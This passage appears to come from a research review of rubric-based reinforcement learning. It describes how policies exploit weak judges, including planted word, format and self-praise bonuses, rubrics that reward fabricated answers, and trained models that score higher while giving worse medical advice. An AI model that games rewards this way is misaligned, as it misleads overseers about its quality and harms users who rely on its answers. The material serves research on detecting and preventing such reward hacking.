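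The share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on another. The checks ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the official graders, or at least did not reverse that order, about four times in five. But the researchers used the checks only to revise and select finished work, not to update the agent's weights, so the results don't show whether the checks would stay reliable if a policy were trained on them.

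### An agent trained on expert rubrics

The data company Surge AI used rubrics to train an agent in a simulated computer-parts shop, described in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The shop has over 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Experts wrote the tasks and their rubrics. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. A judge read the agent's final response, and the reward was the share of rubric criteria the response met, all weighted equally.

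After one pass through the tasks, GLM 4.6's success rate on 150 new tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. The agent succeeded only if it met every criterion, which is much harder than earning a high reward. For example, if each task had ten independent criteria, an agent that met each criterion 87% of the time would succeed on about 25% of tasks. Raising the 87% to 90.5% would raise the success rate to about 37%.

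The criteria probably made the judge's work easier because they contain answers the expert has already worked out. For example, one requires the response to identify that the power supply's wattage is too low for the graphics card, so the judge only has to find that point in the response. A judge that reads only the final response is less useful for checking actions, such as whether the agent really processed a return.

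The agent also improved on tests from other developers. Its success rate rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on the customer-service test τ²-Bench Retail, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks in 32 applications. Toolathlon checks results by running programs, so the agent can't have gained there just by learning what raises its judge's scores. However, Mehta and colleagues trained only one model. They also didn't compare the expert rubrics with simpler ones, so some or most of the improvement may have come from the realistic tasks instead.

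### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how a judge's errors grew during training. They studied single written answers to medical and science questions, not agents. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On a separate set of answers, the panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

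Every 25 updates, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training: medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training: science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected: medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
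| New credits that the whole panel rejected: science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the share of false credits is more informative than its starting level, because borderline criteria that a judge credits one time and not the next will make up many of the new credits even without exploitation. With the weak judge, an increasing share of what the policy appeared to learn was false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine.

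HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 and held up through the end of training. Developers still use weak judges partly because of cost, since the judge must grade every attempt.

### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

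- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a judge might credit "advises stopping the drug and calling a doctor" when the answer only advises calling a doctor.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid, such as a reason the judge could infer from the context.
- In 29.4%, the match was too loose. The answer mentioned a related idea or the right topic but did not make the required claim.

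The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often instead of finding new ones.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a judge to see how soon a policy would exploit them. In an instruction-following task, the judge gave a bonus for certain words, a certain format or self-praise. The policy began to exploit the bonus for words after 116 updates, for format after 301 and for self-praise after 478.

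This order matched how closely each feature correlated with good answers early in training. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was less common. A policy learning to write better answers will therefore come across some errors by accident. This may make loose matching easy to discover, since good answers are also on topic. In two of the eight combinations of task and bonus, the policy never exploited the bonus.

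### Knowing when to stop

A panel of three strong models can detect when the policy begins to get worse, but running it throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which requires no judge.

The current policy writes ten answers to a question with the question's rubric in the prompt. The gap is the average log-probability the policy assigns to each word of those answers without the rubric, minus the average with it. If a typical word has probability 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has become more likely to write, from the question alone, what it would write with the rubric.

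Answers written with the rubric are a good target because a model that can read the criteria meets far more of them. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the model had the rubric, higher than any trained policy scored without it. The answers written with the rubric also stayed good throughout training, so a narrowing gap between the two kinds of answers meant that those written without it had improved.

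With the weak judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened again. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. Developers could therefore stop training when the gap stops narrowing. The benefit was small in the medical runs with the weak judge, where the final policy scored only 0.45% to 1.81% below the best panel score. Stopping when the gap stopped narrowing reduced that shortfall to at most 0.13%.

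### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the judge's errors harder to exploit by leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward in each update. They score all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

Suppose one answer leads another by 4 points because it meets a single 4-point criterion, while in a second pair the same lead comes from four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the first lead disappears half the time and the second only one time in 16. Both leads shrink by half on average, which GRPO's standardisation cancels out, but a trick that satisfies only one criterion is rewarded much less consistently. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

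They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on other question sets, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided a stricter score at about 20 times the price. Without dropout, the stricter score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The table compares the peak with the average over updates 400 to 600:

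| Stricter judge's score | Peak | Later average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The peaks with and without dropout were also close, especially in medicine, so a developer who knew when to stop training could get most of the benefit without dropout.

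Overlapping criteria weaken the method because a trick can still earn reward from one when the other is dropped. Block Dropout, which drops similar criteria together, improved the later scores further. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the current answers, did worse than ordinary training.

### A better judge with the wrong criteria

A reward can be misleading even when the judge marks each rubric item correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't.

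On a scale from 1 to 7, judges without rubrics gave the trained policy 1.07 points more for completeness, but 0.85 less for factual correctness, 1.10 less for relevance and 2.91 less for conciseness. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or on facts being correct. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a standard sentence about consulting a doctor, which can meet a safety criterion without any thought about safety.

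The judges without rubrics are not a neutral measure of quality either, because their instructions told them to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Still, their verdict is consistent with the researchers' finding that incorrect claims increased as answers grew longer.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to the weighted sum. After training on medical rubrics, a small Qwen3 model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria agreed by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should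 not be buried in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model could therefore increase its reward by replacing the most important advice with the name of an extra item.

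The remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of that group's criteria. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. In a group of three independent, equally weighted criteria, a policy that meets the second and third only 20% of the time each would earn an average of 4% of the group's points for meeting the first. It would earn a third of them if points were added for each criterion separately.

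Training on grouped criteria raised the HealthBench score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, which is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. However, judges often credit a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only one of them. Splitting criteria makes each one easier to judge, but also makes it easier for an answer to offset a serious omission by meeting other criteria.

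The harm depended on the kind of work. In writing, two judges without rubrics preferred the model trained on ordinary rubrics to the original model in nearly every comparison. The same judges disagreed in science, where one preferred the original in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. So removing the rubric does not by itself give a reliable measure of quality.

### Rubrics that reward a made-up answer

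Qin and colleagues tested whether language models write safe rubrics for questions that the available evidence can't answer. One of their 169 tasks asks for the chance, as a single percentage, that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The supplied documents report no trials of prevention, so an honest answer has to say that they give no such figure. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that ivermectin doesn't work. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

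For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 read the criteria and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. The rubric failed if this answer scored at least as well as an honest answer and made a claim from a prepared list of claims that the evidence ruled out. Failure rates for rubrics from eleven models ranged from 8% to 26% on 150 tasks, and from 36% to 98% on 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them.

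These figures depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer violates the list. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT-5.6 model. The experiment also involved no training. An attacker that reads the rubric can find a weakness immediately, whereas a policy that receives only rewards has to find it by chance.

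With an added instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, the three models tested still had failure rates of 22% to 49% on the 45 hard tasks. Rubrics based on the prepared lists of forbidden claims failed on none of these tasks, but someone can write such a list only after recognising that the question has no supported answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins, and developers could combine it with Rubric Dropout.
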